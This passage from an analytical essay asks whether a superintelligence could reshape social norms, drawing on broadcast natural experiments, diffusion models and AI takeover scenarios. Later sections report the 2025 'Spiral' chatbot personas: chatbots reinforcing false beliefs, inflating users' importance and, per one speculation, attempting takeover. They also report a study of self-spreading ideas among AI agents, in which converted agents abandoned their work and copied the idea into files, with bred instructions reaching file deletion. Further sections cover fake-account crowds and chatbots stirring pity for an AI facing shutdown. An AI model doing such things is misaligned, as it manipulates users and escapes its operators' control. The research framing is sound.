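Stray and colleagues expect their feeds to work better across a whole platform than in their experiment, because less polarised users would share less polarising posts and creators would have reason to be more constructive. By the same reasoning, a system trying to divide people would also be more effective across a whole platform. But such indirect effects could also work against the controller, if opponents organised in response or writers insincerely imitated whatever the system rewarded.

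A platform could measure some of this by changing the feed for whole towns at a time, so that neighbours, local journalists and local politicians experienced the change together. Radio and television reached some regions years before others, and their arrival came closer to such an experiment than any trial of a feed has.

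## How far broadcasting and organised movements have changed societies

Economists use accidents of broadcast coverage as natural experiments. A radio signal may reach one valley but not the next, or one town's cable company may add a channel years before the next town's does. If the places are otherwise alike, later differences in behaviour are probably effects of the broadcasts. The main difficulty is that broadcasters may go first to places that are already changing.

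### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. No government policy caused this fall, and for a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives. The share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and most of the country watched the evening soap opera, or novela, on a single network, Rede Globo. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 Globo novelas and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

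Globo's signal covered four of Brazil's 3,659 areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Politicians gave out many of the broadcasting licences as favours, which makes it less likely that Globo's expansion followed local trends in fertility. But the signal did reach the most developed areas first. Women in areas with the signal had 0.29 fewer children on average than women elsewhere. Once the researchers allowed for permanent differences between areas, this gap shrank to 0.024, so the simple comparison exaggerated the effect about twelvefold.

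The researchers then reconstructed individual women's births year by year. In the published version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), Globo's signal reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points. That is 5% of the average chance, and about as large as the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. The signal accounts for about 7% of the fall in Brazilian fertility.

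Several findings suggest that the novelas mattered, not just television. In areas with Globo, the 20 most popular baby names had a 33% chance of including a main character's name from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. Women responded more when the heroines were close to their own age. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on fertility.

Nobody seems to have planned this. The novelas didn't discuss family planning, and the military government wanted more people in remote areas. Many of the writers opposed the regime and wanted to spread new ideas about women's lives, but the fictional families were small partly because a plot about four or five families can't have too many characters. Brazil is a good example of the third position, that a culture can shift without a campaign. It also shows that such an influence can be modest, since 93%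 of the fall in fertility had other causes.

### Cable television and women in rural India

The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) reported faster changes in India. They used a yearly survey of 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, during which 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time. Within a year of its arrival, women were less accepting of wife-beating, less likely to prefer sons and less likely to be pregnant, and they had more say in household decisions.

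Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results from the original data and code, but found serious problems. Cable had no effect on women with no education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. Only some of the six questions about wife-beating showed any change. The original paper described the one that changed most as being about a wife whose family failed to provide the expected jewellery or money, but interviewers had actually asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the effect on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, they found no effect. The result on women's say in decisions was more robust.

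They also warn that some of the significant results may be due to chance because so few villages got cable. The evidence for rapid change in India is therefore much weaker than for gradual change in Brazil. The two studies also differ on who responds. Globo had its largest effect on poorer and less educated women, whereas Indian cable had no effect on the least educated.

### Fox News and American votes

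Fox News, a conservative 24-hour news channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. By November 2000 it was available on cable in a fifth of American towns, and which towns had it depended largely on when their cable companies signed contracts. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared voting in 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got Fox than in towns that didn't. The two groups had shown no such difference in earlier elections.

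Republican Senate candidates gained about 0.7 points too, even though Fox gave most of those races little coverage, so Fox probably affected people's general outlook and not just their opinion of George W. Bush. Part of the gain came from higher turnout. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox persuaded 3–8% of its non-Republican viewers, counting everyone who had watched in the past week, or 11–28%, counting only those who had watched for at least half an hour at a stretch. The national gain was about 200,000 votes, which they think probably decided a very close election.

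Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox on cable did have it. With better data, the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. They also measured the effect another way. People watch a channel more when it has a lower number, and Fox's number varied from place to place for reasons unrelated to local politics. Where a lower number led people to watch Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points.

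Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels, change their views and vote. According to this model, removing Fox from cable would have reduced Republican support by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The estimated effect grew because Fox gained viewers and its coverage became more conservative. The later figures are much less certain than the first, since the model has to extrapolate from small differences in viewing time to a country without the channel. If they are even roughly right, a channel that people choose to watch for years can persuade voters even though a canvasser's visit just before a general election can't.

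### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

The effect of German radio on support for the Nazis depended on who controlled it, even though the audience stayed the same. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic government controlled political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where access was better. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the radio, and by the election of 5 March the effect had reversed. Radio later helped the Nazis recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

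Antisemitic radio broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had long been strong, and backfired where it had long been weak. This partly supports Mercier's view that Nazi propaganda rarely converted anyone who wasn't already sympathetic. But the regime didn't need to convert everyone, because it could use the people radio had encouraged against the rest.

In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists seized the government and organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in under four months. The radio station RTLM called for the Tutsis' extermination and made it clear that the government would not punish the killers. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages where hills blocked the station's signal with villages where they did not. He measured participation in the killing by the number of people in each village whom prosecutors later charged with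 violent crimes. In total, they charged about 77,000 people as members or accomplices of militias and similar groups, and 432,000 as individuals.

A one-standard-deviation increase in a village's coverage by the radio station RTLM raised participation in the Rwandan genocide by 12–13%. Coverage by another station, which didn't call for genocide, had no effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. The broadcasts added about 6,000 militia participants in the villages that received them and 16,000 through their influence on neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that RTLM persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. Violence by individuals outside the militias did not spread between villages, so the message seems to have travelled mainly through an existing organisation.

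The political scientist Scott Straus rejects the popular belief that radio was a main cause of the genocide. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he examined the timing and content of the broadcasts, who could hear them, and what perpetrators said in interviews. He concluded that radio mattered only in a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate can't disprove this, because it measures what radio added in a country where the violence was already under way. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, makes a more damaging criticism of the estimate in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, questioning whether where people could get a signal tells us what they listened to.

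Even if the 10% figure is correct, it may not measure persuasion in the usual sense. Villagers who learned from the radio that the state wanted Tutsis dead, and would let killers take their victims' property, had new reasons to join in even if they hated Tutsis no more than before. A private broadcaster with the same script but no army or militias behind it could not have made that promise.

### Early Christianity

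Christianity spread through the Roman Empire without any mass medium. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark argued that it could have done so through friends and relatives alone. He assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade, so that t years later there were

N = 1,000 × 1.4^(t/10)

After 310 years, growth at this rate gives about 34 million Christians, more than half of an empire of roughly 60 million people. The rate is only 3.4% a year, so a congregation of 100 had to gain three or four members a year, including children born to existing members. The number of Christians would have doubled about every 21 years. Stark noted that the Mormon church had grown by 43% a decade over the previous century.

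Stark's emphasis on personal ties came from fieldwork in the 1960s, when he and John Lofland watched the first American members of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church look for converts. The people who joined were mostly those whose ties to members had become stronger than their ties to outsiders. Others liked the doctrine but had friends or family who disapproved, and they stayed away. On this account, people usually became friends with members before they adopted the church's beliefs.

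Historians object that both ends of the curve are guesses, because nobody counted Christians at the time. The Book of Acts mentions about 5,000 believers soon after the crucifixion, a figure that Stark dismissed as rhetoric. Starting from 5,000, growth of 33% a decade would have been enough to reach the same total by 350. Small changes in the rate also make a large difference. From 1,000 people, 30% a decade produces only 3.4 million Christians by 350, while 50% produces 288 million, nearly five times the population of the empire. Stark calculated his 40% rate from two guesses rather than measuring it. Keith Hopkins, who used similar growth figures in *Christian Number and Its Implications* (1998), stressed how speculative they are and how unclear it was who counted as a Christian.

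A more important dispute is about how people converted. The historian Ramsay MacMullen gave much more weight to miracles and exorcisms performed in front of crowds, and later to money, imperial favour and force. Stark's own curve gives some reason to take this seriously. On that curve, there were about 9.4 million Christians in 312, when the emperor Constantine took up their cause, and over 70% of the growth up to 350 came after that, when converts could expect official favour. Stark replied that steady growth would have produced these numbers anyway, and that Constantine was responding to the church's success. But his model assumes steady growth, so it can't show that imperial support made no difference. It does show that personal ties could have been enough, at least until Christians were a large minority.

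### The conditions behind these changes

Most of the broadcasters had little competition. Globo had a near-monopoly on novelas, the Nazis controlled German radio, and RTLM was the main credible source of news for many Rwandans who had no newspapers. Fox had rivals, and its effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. If one company's superintelligent assistant served nearly everyone, its position would be like Globo's, but if several assistants competed, each would be in a position more like Fox's. Novelty may also attract an audience for a while. RTLM became Rwanda's most popular station soon after its launch in July 1993, less than a year before the genocide.

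A superintelligence could easily provide long exposure. An assistant that people used every day could keep the same slant for decades, as long as its owners or its own goals didn't change. A superintelligence could also make entertainment more cheaply. Globo spent about $125,000 on an average novela episode, some fifteen times what its main Mexican rival spent, and La Ferrara and colleagues think the resulting quality was one reason for the format's success.

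The message also has to suit what people already want or resent, even if it comes from a superintelligence. The novelas linked small families to the comfortable city life that many viewers hoped for, while Nazi radio lost support where its message offended local opinion. A radio station must broadcast the same thing to everyone, but an AI could give each person a different reason for the same change, or leave the most resistant people alone, which would probably avoid much of the backlash. Tailoring the message would not create a grievance where there was none, although an AI that could also affect people's jobs or safety might create one.

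Institutions mattered in almost every case. The Brazilian government subsidised credit for television sets and favoured Globo as a partner, and Roman emperors eventually backed Christianity. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, makes a similar point about the Bolsheviks, who in October 1917 combined propaganda with the capture of telephone exchanges, railway stations and government buildings. Fox News had a wealthy owner but no state behind it, and its measured effect on the Republican vote share in 2000 was less than one percentage point. A superintelligence without institutional power would have to win over people who had it.

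These conditions come mostly from cases where something changed, and researchers have less reason to study a broadcast that nobody remembers. Iversen and Palmer-Jones note that earlier research on Indian serials, some designed to improve attitudes to women, doesn't support the large effects that Jensen and Oster found. Without a fuller list of failures, nobody can say how often a campaign that meets all the conditions still achieves nothing.

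### Whether greater skill could shorten the time

The speed of change depends partly on the behaviour. Parents can name a baby after a character the year the show airs, and German radio reversed its effect on votes within five weeks. Family size changes much more slowly. In La Ferrara and colleagues' 2008 estimates, Globo had no significant effect on births among women under 25, but it reduced births by 8% among those aged 25–34 and by 11% among those aged 35–44. It seems to have led women to stop having children sooner rather than to start later. A perfect persuader could convince a woman in one evening to have no more children, but the average family would shrink only as her generation passed through its childbearing years.

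Movements that spread through personal ties are slow because each new member needs time to win the trust of the next. Stark's formula shows how much a superintelligence might gain by recruiting faster or starting with more people.

| Members at the start | Growth per year | Years to reach 34 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4% (Stark's rate) | 310 |
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 105 |
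| 1,000,000 | 6.8% | 53 |

Doubling the growth rate halves the time, but starting with a million members saves even more. The early Christians could not do that, whereas a popular assistant could speak to a million people on its first day. Even then, the change would take about half a century unless growth were much faster than any rate Stark considered. The estimate also depends on each of the million recruiting others as readily as the first thousand did. Stark's converts had joined a group of friends who expected them to bring in others, but someone who picks up an idea from an assistant may not feel any need to mention it.

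## Whether ideas can be designed to spread by themselves

If an assistant gives an idea to a million people and none of them mentions it to anyone else, it reaches only those million. How far an idea spreads beyond the people who first receive it depends on its reproduction number R, the average number of new adopters each adopter produces.

### The threshold at R = 1

Suppose an AI wins over one person directly. She brings in R others on average, each of them brings in another R, and so on. The expected total, counting her, is

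T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

The terms after the first add up to R times the whole series, so T = 1 + R × T. When R is below 1, it follows that

T = 1 / (1 − R)

Watts and Peretti (2007), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, apply this formula to advertising. A campaign that wins N people directly ends up with about N / (1 − R) in total, so even an idea that spreads to fewer new people at each step can add many people to a large initial audience.

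R is the number of people each adopter tells, multiplied by the share of them who adopt. If adopters tell six people each and convince 10%, R is 0.6. If a better-designed idea convinces 15%, R is 0.9. Raising that share by half quadruples the total, from 2.5 to 10. The table applies the formula to the invented country of ten million adults, where the campaign got 12,000 people to act.

| R | Adopters for each person won directly | Total from 12,000 |
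|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 17,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 30,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 120,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,200,000 |

Perfect persuasion also got 120,000 people to act, so an ordinary persuader with an idea that spreads at R = 0.9 does equally well.

But the adopters have to persuade other people on their own. An AI may win someone over with dozens of facts, but she will remember only a few of them when she tells her sister. To raise R, the AI must find ideas that ordinary people can pass on convincingly, or join their conversations itself.

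Above R = 1, the idea grows without further input. In the simplest epidemic model, where anyone is equally likely to meet and convince anyone else, the share z of the population that eventually adopts satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

An idea with an R of 1.2 eventually reaches 31% of the population, and one with an R of 1.8 reaches 73%. In the same model, an idea with an R of 1.2 that starts with one person still dies out about 69% of the time, because the first few adopters may happen to convince nobody. An AI that started with a thousand people would hardly face this risk.

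### How far most ideas spread

On Twitter, very few posts come near the threshold. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cases in which someone introduced a news story, video, picture or petition between July 2011 and June 2012. The average case led to 1.3 posts, including the first, which corresponds to an R of about 0.23. About 99% of posts came from the person who introduced the item or their immediate followers. Only one case in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in a million became a viral hit. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) had already found very similar patterns in seven online settings, from communications platforms to networked games.

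Even the popular items mostly did not spread through long chains of people. Goel and colleagues measured the average number of steps between any two people who posted the same item. If everyone gets it from one source, this number is about 2. For pictures and videos with more than 10,000 reposts, the median was below 3. Petitions spread more from person to person, with a median between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with huge followings promote them. Goel and colleagues reproduced many of these patterns in simulations with an R below 1, provided that a few accounts had enormous numbers of followers. An idea can therefore become very popular even if its R stays below 1, as long as accounts with enough followers post it.

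Marketing campaigns have come closer to the threshold. A longer version of *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2016) describes several that made messages easy to forward and tracked the results.

| Campaign | Reached directly | Total reached | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent promotion | 960,954 | 1,001,633 | 0.04 |
| Gun-control petition | 22,582 | 54,172 | 0.58 |
| Hurricane Katrina benefit | 7,064 | 30,608 | 0.77 |
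| Seven web advertisements | 30,175 | 218,844 | 0.86 |

None of these campaigns had an R above 1. One of the seven advertisements had an R of 0.97 and produced about three-quarters of the extra views. The other six had R values between 0.51 and 0.75. In a separate contest, a roomful of experts failed to predict which of 60 websites would attract the most visits.

The detailed figures also suggest that people who get an idea from a mass broadcast may recruit others less readily than members of a movement do. In the detergent campaign, people the company contacted recruited 0.036 others each, while those recruits brought in 0.14 each, almost four times as many. The petition showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and the Katrina benefit showed hardly any. The difference may arise because people take a message more seriously when it comes from a friend, or because they forward it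 mainly to friends who like forwarding things.

*Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) examined 98 of Facebook's largest cascades, or chains of sharing, and found an R close to 1.8 in all of them. This figure describes how large cascades branch, and doesn't show that anyone could have set out to produce one. It counts only participants who recruited somebody, so it could not have been below 1. If a finished cascade started with one person, the average number of recruits per participant must be slightly below 1, because everyone except the first person has exactly one recruiter.

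### Friends, effort and repeated exposure

An idea's success also depends on how people pass it on. Cheng and colleagues compared four ways of taking part in a cascade.

| Way of taking part | Exposures per participant | Average delay before joining | Chance of joining after a second exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resharing a post | 79 | 23 seconds | Lower |
| Adding a frame to a profile picture | 160 | 2.6 minutes | Higher in 54 of 56 cascades |
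| Doing a challenge and nominating others | 6 | 12.3 hours | Lower in 4 of 5 |
| Volunteering for a task | 52 | 3.6 hours | Higher |

The best-known challenge was the Ice Bucket Challenge of 2014, in which people poured ice water over themselves to support research on a nerve disease and then nominated friends. It produced more than 17 million videos, although taking part took much more effort than tapping a button. People who ignored a nomination risked looking bad in front of their friends. Cheng and colleagues point out that this pressure works only when people broadly agree that the cause is good, and that a failed challenge also embarrasses the challenger, which may be why such cascades are rare. A designer could therefore raise R by changing what adopters ask of one another, without making the idea more persuasive. This would be much harder with a practice that many people oppose.

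The last column matters most for norms. People often share a funny picture after seeing it once, but they tend to wait until several friends have changed how they present themselves before doing the same. The sociologist Damon Centola calls the second pattern complex contagion. His experiments suggest that difficult or unfamiliar behaviour spreads best in close-knit groups, where people see several of their contacts adopt it. Distant acquaintances spread news quickly but usually provide only one exposure.

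With complex contagion, R is also no longer constant. It may be far below 1 while adopters are scattered and rise above 1 once they are common enough to reinforce one another. In another experiment by Centola and colleagues, groups settled on a shared convention, and then planted participants insisted on a different one. When the planted participants made up about a quarter of a group, the others tended to switch. This is good evidence that a minority can change a convention, but the participants had no reason to prefer the old one except that others used it. Changing a norm that people think is right, or that benefits them, might take a much larger minority. A quarter of the invented country is 2.5 million adults, although a campaign might change one town or profession at a time.

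Real behaviour also passes between friends. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed users a message encouraging them to vote, and some versions included pictures of friends who said they had voted. In *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, Bond and colleagues (2012) found that the message produced more votes among recipients' friends than among the recipients themselves, and that nearly all of the effect on friends came through close friends. However, most people already approve of voting, and voting is over in a day. People seem more reluctant to pass on ideas that might embarrass them. For example, people whom an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory remained unlikely to post about it.

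### What better prediction could change

The best evidence that success is partly luck comes from an experiment with an artificial music market. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads.

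Seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger, but different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity. The songs chosen most by people who couldn't see others' choices rarely did badly, and those chosen least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues conclude that success can be predicted only within inherent limits, however much skill or information the forecaster has.

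This result is strong evidence against being able to pick a hit by studying songs and listeners in general. A superintelligence might do somewhat better if it knew exactly which listeners would arrive, in what order and in what mood, but no one has shown that such detailed prediction is possible. It could also make better use of what is predictable, since human experts are poor even at judging which ideas appeal to people.

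A system with enough resources could also release many versions of an idea and promote those that gained an early lead, so it wouldn't need to predict which ones would be lucky. If one item in 4,000 reaches 100 posts, someone who releases 4,000 typical items has a 63% chance that at least one will do so. If better design made each item ten times as likely to succeed, 400 items would give the same chance. The weakness of this method is that the audience determines which versions spread. A company that wants attention can accept any version that spreads, but a system that wants to change a particular norm needs one that still conveys that norm. Watts, Peretti and Frumin make a similar point about advertisements, which may spread without conveying the advertiser's message.

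Better prediction would also help with complex contagion. A system that knew who influenced whom could concentrate on groups that were already close to adopting a new behaviour, instead of persuading a few isolated people in every town. But it could not make a habit visible before anyone had practised it, or give people close friends they didn't have. If parents need to see several neighbours raise their children differently, and to like the results, each stage of the spread may take years.

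### The "Spiral" personas of 2025

In 2025, an odd set of ideas spread among chatbot users, apparently without any human having designed it. The software engineer Adele Lopez described it in an essay that September (Lopez (2025), *The Rise of Parasitic AI*). Users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" and taken on a persona with a lasting name and personality. Many of these personas talked about consciousness, recursion and especially spirals. Users then posted manifestos on their behalf, campaigned for AI rights, and shared short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few of these prompts, and about half worked.

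She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o. OpenAI had updated that model in late March and gave it a memory of past conversations in April. The phenomenon declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew the model. OpenAI restored it a few days later after users protested, and new cases continued to appear.

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Her search shows that the pattern existed, but not how common it was or what its R was. Users who kept their persona to themselves, or lost interest after a day, would rarely appear in it. She also judged for herself which cases were harmful, and thought most were, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs.

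Lopez considers several explanations, which may all be partly true. The personas might want roughly what they say they want, such as company and continuity. They might be parasites that spread at their users' expense, either accidentally or deliberately. They might even be a first clumsy attempt at a takeover. She thinks accidental parasitism is most likely. A commenter on her essay objected that the users may simply have believed that a sentient being needed their help, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. Lopez replied that the chatbots had also encouraged users to overestimate their own importance, and that a parasite's host can be willing. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* suggests that the models were probably copying cultish language from their training data, and that most of the users were looking for community.

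These accounts don't show how much the idea spread from person to person. Lopez notes that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, given that users were upset to find that others had "stolen" their insights. If so, the spread looks more like a broadcast than an epidemic, with one popular model giving many people the same idea at once. The fall in August fits this, since an idea with an R above 1 should have kept growing among other models' users. But the shared prompts produced some new cases, and R may have been higher among the people Lopez found most susceptible, who included heavy drug users and people interested in mysticism.

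A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the underlying idea is what gets copied, and that a persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the idea behind it spread in ways that harmed people. The essay expects an idea that depends on a long relationship with its user to become fairly harmless, since a user who breaks down stops spreading it. Ideas that spread by getting users to post a great deal, or through the training data of future models, could do more harm and still survive. The essay predicts that distinct strains will develop for different routes, and proposes checking in late 2026. If the personas all still look and behave alike by then, that would be evidence against strong selection. The essay also acknowledges that AI companies replace their models every few months, which may wipe out a strain before it can adapt.

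### Ideas bred to spread among AI agents

Researchers have since tried to create such ideas on purpose, using AI agents instead of people. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on. The researchers produced candidates through an evolutionary search. A language model wrote a set of messages, they tested how well each one spread, and the model wrote variations on the best.

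In the first set-up, six agents worked together on a programming project. One began with the idea in its instructions and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted if it advocated the idea in its private notes. Concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini, DeepSeek V3.2 or a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some converted agents abandoned their work and wrote programs to copy the idea into other files. When the first agent could contact only one of the others, few ideas spread beyond that agent.

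The second set-up tested longer chains. Two agents met for a short conversation, after which the researchers erased everything except the files each had saved. Newly converted agents then met fresh ones, for up to ten rounds. If p is the chance of conversion at each meeting and each converted agent meets k others, then

R = p × k

so the idea grows when k is more than 1/p. The researchers bred instructions to carry out a particular action, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. An agent that had saved such instructions in the file it read at the start of every session passed them on in 55% of its meetings. At that rate, two meetings per agent would be enough for growth.

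Ideologies were harder to preserve. Agents retold them in their own words, and the retellings drifted towards something the agents found more acceptable. A message about AI rights stopped mentioning rights and kept only a ritual of recognising other minds, and a message about American dominance turned into one about computer hardware. The messages often kept spreading just as well after losing their original point. This closely resembles Sperber's account of how people retell stories. The search sometimes produced messages that avoided the drift by including an instruction to copy the text word for word, which people seldom do from memory.

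Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, but a harmful action could spread if the message presented it as useful maintenance. Agents that had other work to do often forgot to pass the idea on. The most effective defence was a short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning it about self-spreading ideas, which gave near-total immunity. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their search for another 15 generations against agents with this warning and tested more than 150 messages, but none spread beyond the first new agent. Some of the warned agents persuaded converted agents to delete the idea.

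The defence worked partly because these messages openly asked agents to copy them, which is what the warning described. An idea that agents repeated because it was useful or interesting would be harder to recognise. A warning would probably also help people less, since they don't reread it before every conversation and often pass on ideas without being told to.

There is little sign of such ideas spreading in practice. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread one but no clear success. Seven automated accounts wrote most of the posts in the most prominent attempt. A few other agents joined in, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven did. The researchers note that where any post can reach any agent, flooding the site with automated posts may be easier than designing an idea that copies itself.

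### Whether a false crowd could replace a real one

The same shortcut might work on people. If most ideas have an R well below 1, a system could make up the difference with AI accounts that pretend to be adopters. It could control how often they posted and keep them posting indefinitely. The accounts could also supply the repeated exposures that complex contagion requires by making it look as if many people had already adopted the idea.

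No experiment described here tested AI accounts in this role, but two tested false signals from other people. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 12,207-participant follow-up to the music experiment, reversed the songs' popularity rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. In Centola's experiment on conventions, the researchers had planted the minority that tipped the group. Both results suggest that a fake crowd can influence people, at least when they have little reason to prefer one option.

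Making up a quarter of the voices in a discussion would take one false account for every three real participants. If a million of the invented country's ten million adults posted about raising children, about 333,000 accounts would be enough. A superintelligence could easily write that many people's posts. Getting them seen would be harder, judging by the covert operations that OpenAI exposed, which had plenty of accounts but hardly any audience. Whoever controlled the feed could show the posts to more people, and might then need far fewer accounts.

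Strangers' accounts are also a poor substitute for friends. In the Facebook cascades, people who adopted a profile frame had an average of 71 mutual friends with the person they copied, compared with 29 for people who reshared a post. Close friends also accounted for most of the influence in the voting experiment. A new account has no mutual friends with the people it targets and can't meet them in person. AI companions might acquire some of a friend's influence, and the Spiral cases suggest another route, in which real people post an AI's messages from their own accounts. Their friends would then see a familiar name, though many might notice that the messages didn't sound like the person they knew.

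False crowds should work best for opinions and customs that people encounter mainly online. A parent can compare posts about discipline from hundreds of accounts with what her neighbours do, and may trust her neighbours more. Discovering a large false crowd might also discredit whatever it had promoted.

Once enough real people had adopted a norm, however, it could sustain itself, and the operator could withdraw the false accounts. On Moltbook, activity collapsed when the automated accounts stopped, so they had not created a real following. An operator could test whether enough people had adopted a norm by gradually removing the accounts and watching whether the norm survived.

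## Whether mass influence could lead to catastrophe

A society can change many of its beliefs without much harm, and it can usually reverse the changes it regrets. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales uses "catastrophe" only for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would include extinction, a permanent dictatorship or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. By this standard, influence over a culture is catastrophic only if it leads to death on an enormous scale or leaves people unable to change course.

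Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, made one of the early detailed cases for concern in 2020, but doubted that AI propaganda would drive the world insane. He expected persuasion tools and the defences against them to improve together gradually, leaving public reasoning somewhat worse. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than getting AI to pursue the right goals. A year later, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes rated the danger from persuasion as perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI with the wrong goals. Both thought the problem deserved more attention.

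### Consent to rule by AI

People might simply agree to let an AI govern them. Suppose the invented country of ten million adults held a referendum on giving an AI authority over the government, and 35% were in favour at the start. If everyone voted, a campaign would have to persuade just over 1.5 million more people to win. Current AI systems can shift opinions in one conversation, but most of the effect disappears within months.

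Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't need to convince anyone permanently, as long as people come back before the effect wears off. Suppose each conversation moves someone 13 points on a 0–100 scale, and 40% of any shift remains a month later, which is roughly what experiments on different models found. If she has one such conversation a month, her total shift just after each one settles at

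S = 13 + 0.4 × S

so S is about 22 points, falling to about 9 before the next conversation. This is probably too high, because repeated arguments should have less effect than new ones. An assistant that people use for other things would also have few chances to argue at such length.

Blocking restrictions on AI would take fewer people than winning a referendum. Barnes imagines companies using companion chatbots to fight regulation by making users feel sorry for an AI that is afraid of being shut down. The users whose protests brought back GPT-4o showed that a committed minority can get a decision about an AI reversed, though they may only have wanted a product they liked.

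People could also accept rule by AI in stages, first letting it assess taxes, then decide minor court cases, then direct the police. Bales expects competition to drive much of this, because groups that delegate less to AI would lose out to groups that delegate more. This resembles the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and persuasion would only have to keep people from objecting. The process would probably take years. The best protection would be the ability to take powers back, which requires people who can still do the work and regular decisions about whether AI should keep doing it.

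### Public reasoning too weak for other dangers

Persuasive AI could also do harm by making people ignore true warnings. Suppose a careful listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a dangerous epidemic has begun, or odds of 1 to 9. If she thinks an official warning is 20 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, hearing one raises her odds to 20 to 9, or 69%. If convincing fakes become so common that a warning is only twice as likely when the danger is real, hearing one raises her odds only to 2 to 9, or 18%. She may then decide not to quarantine, even though her distrust is reasonable and she has not come to believe anything false.

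The number of people who must be affected depends on the danger. If containing an epidemic requires 80% of the invented country to cooperate, containment fails if just over two million people distrust the warning. Their distrust must already exist when the epidemic starts, but it could have built up over decades.

Even a slight deterioration might matter, because a society has to survive many dangers. A society with a 99% chance of surviving each of ten serious crises has a 90% chance of surviving them all. If worse public reasoning lowers each chance to 97%, the overall chance falls to 74%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Kokotajlo worried about gradual decline. He thought it would make wars and revolutions more likely and make society worse at noticing problems with AI itself. People could therefore lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover well before one happened.

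Bales describes several ways other harms from AI could add to the problem. Inequality might cause unrest, wealthy people might be too well protected to notice what was going wrong, and frequent emergencies might exhaust governments, as Covid at times left British hospitals with little spare capacity. He leaves out the benefits of AI because he wants to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible. This omission matters because chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories, even about events that happened only days earlier. Bales thinks disinformation has probably had little effect on elections so far. The mechanism is believable, but there is not much evidence that AI has made public reasoning worse overall. Institutions with good records of accuracy, and the power to act before everyone agrees, would limit the damage.

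### A few recruits in place of the masses

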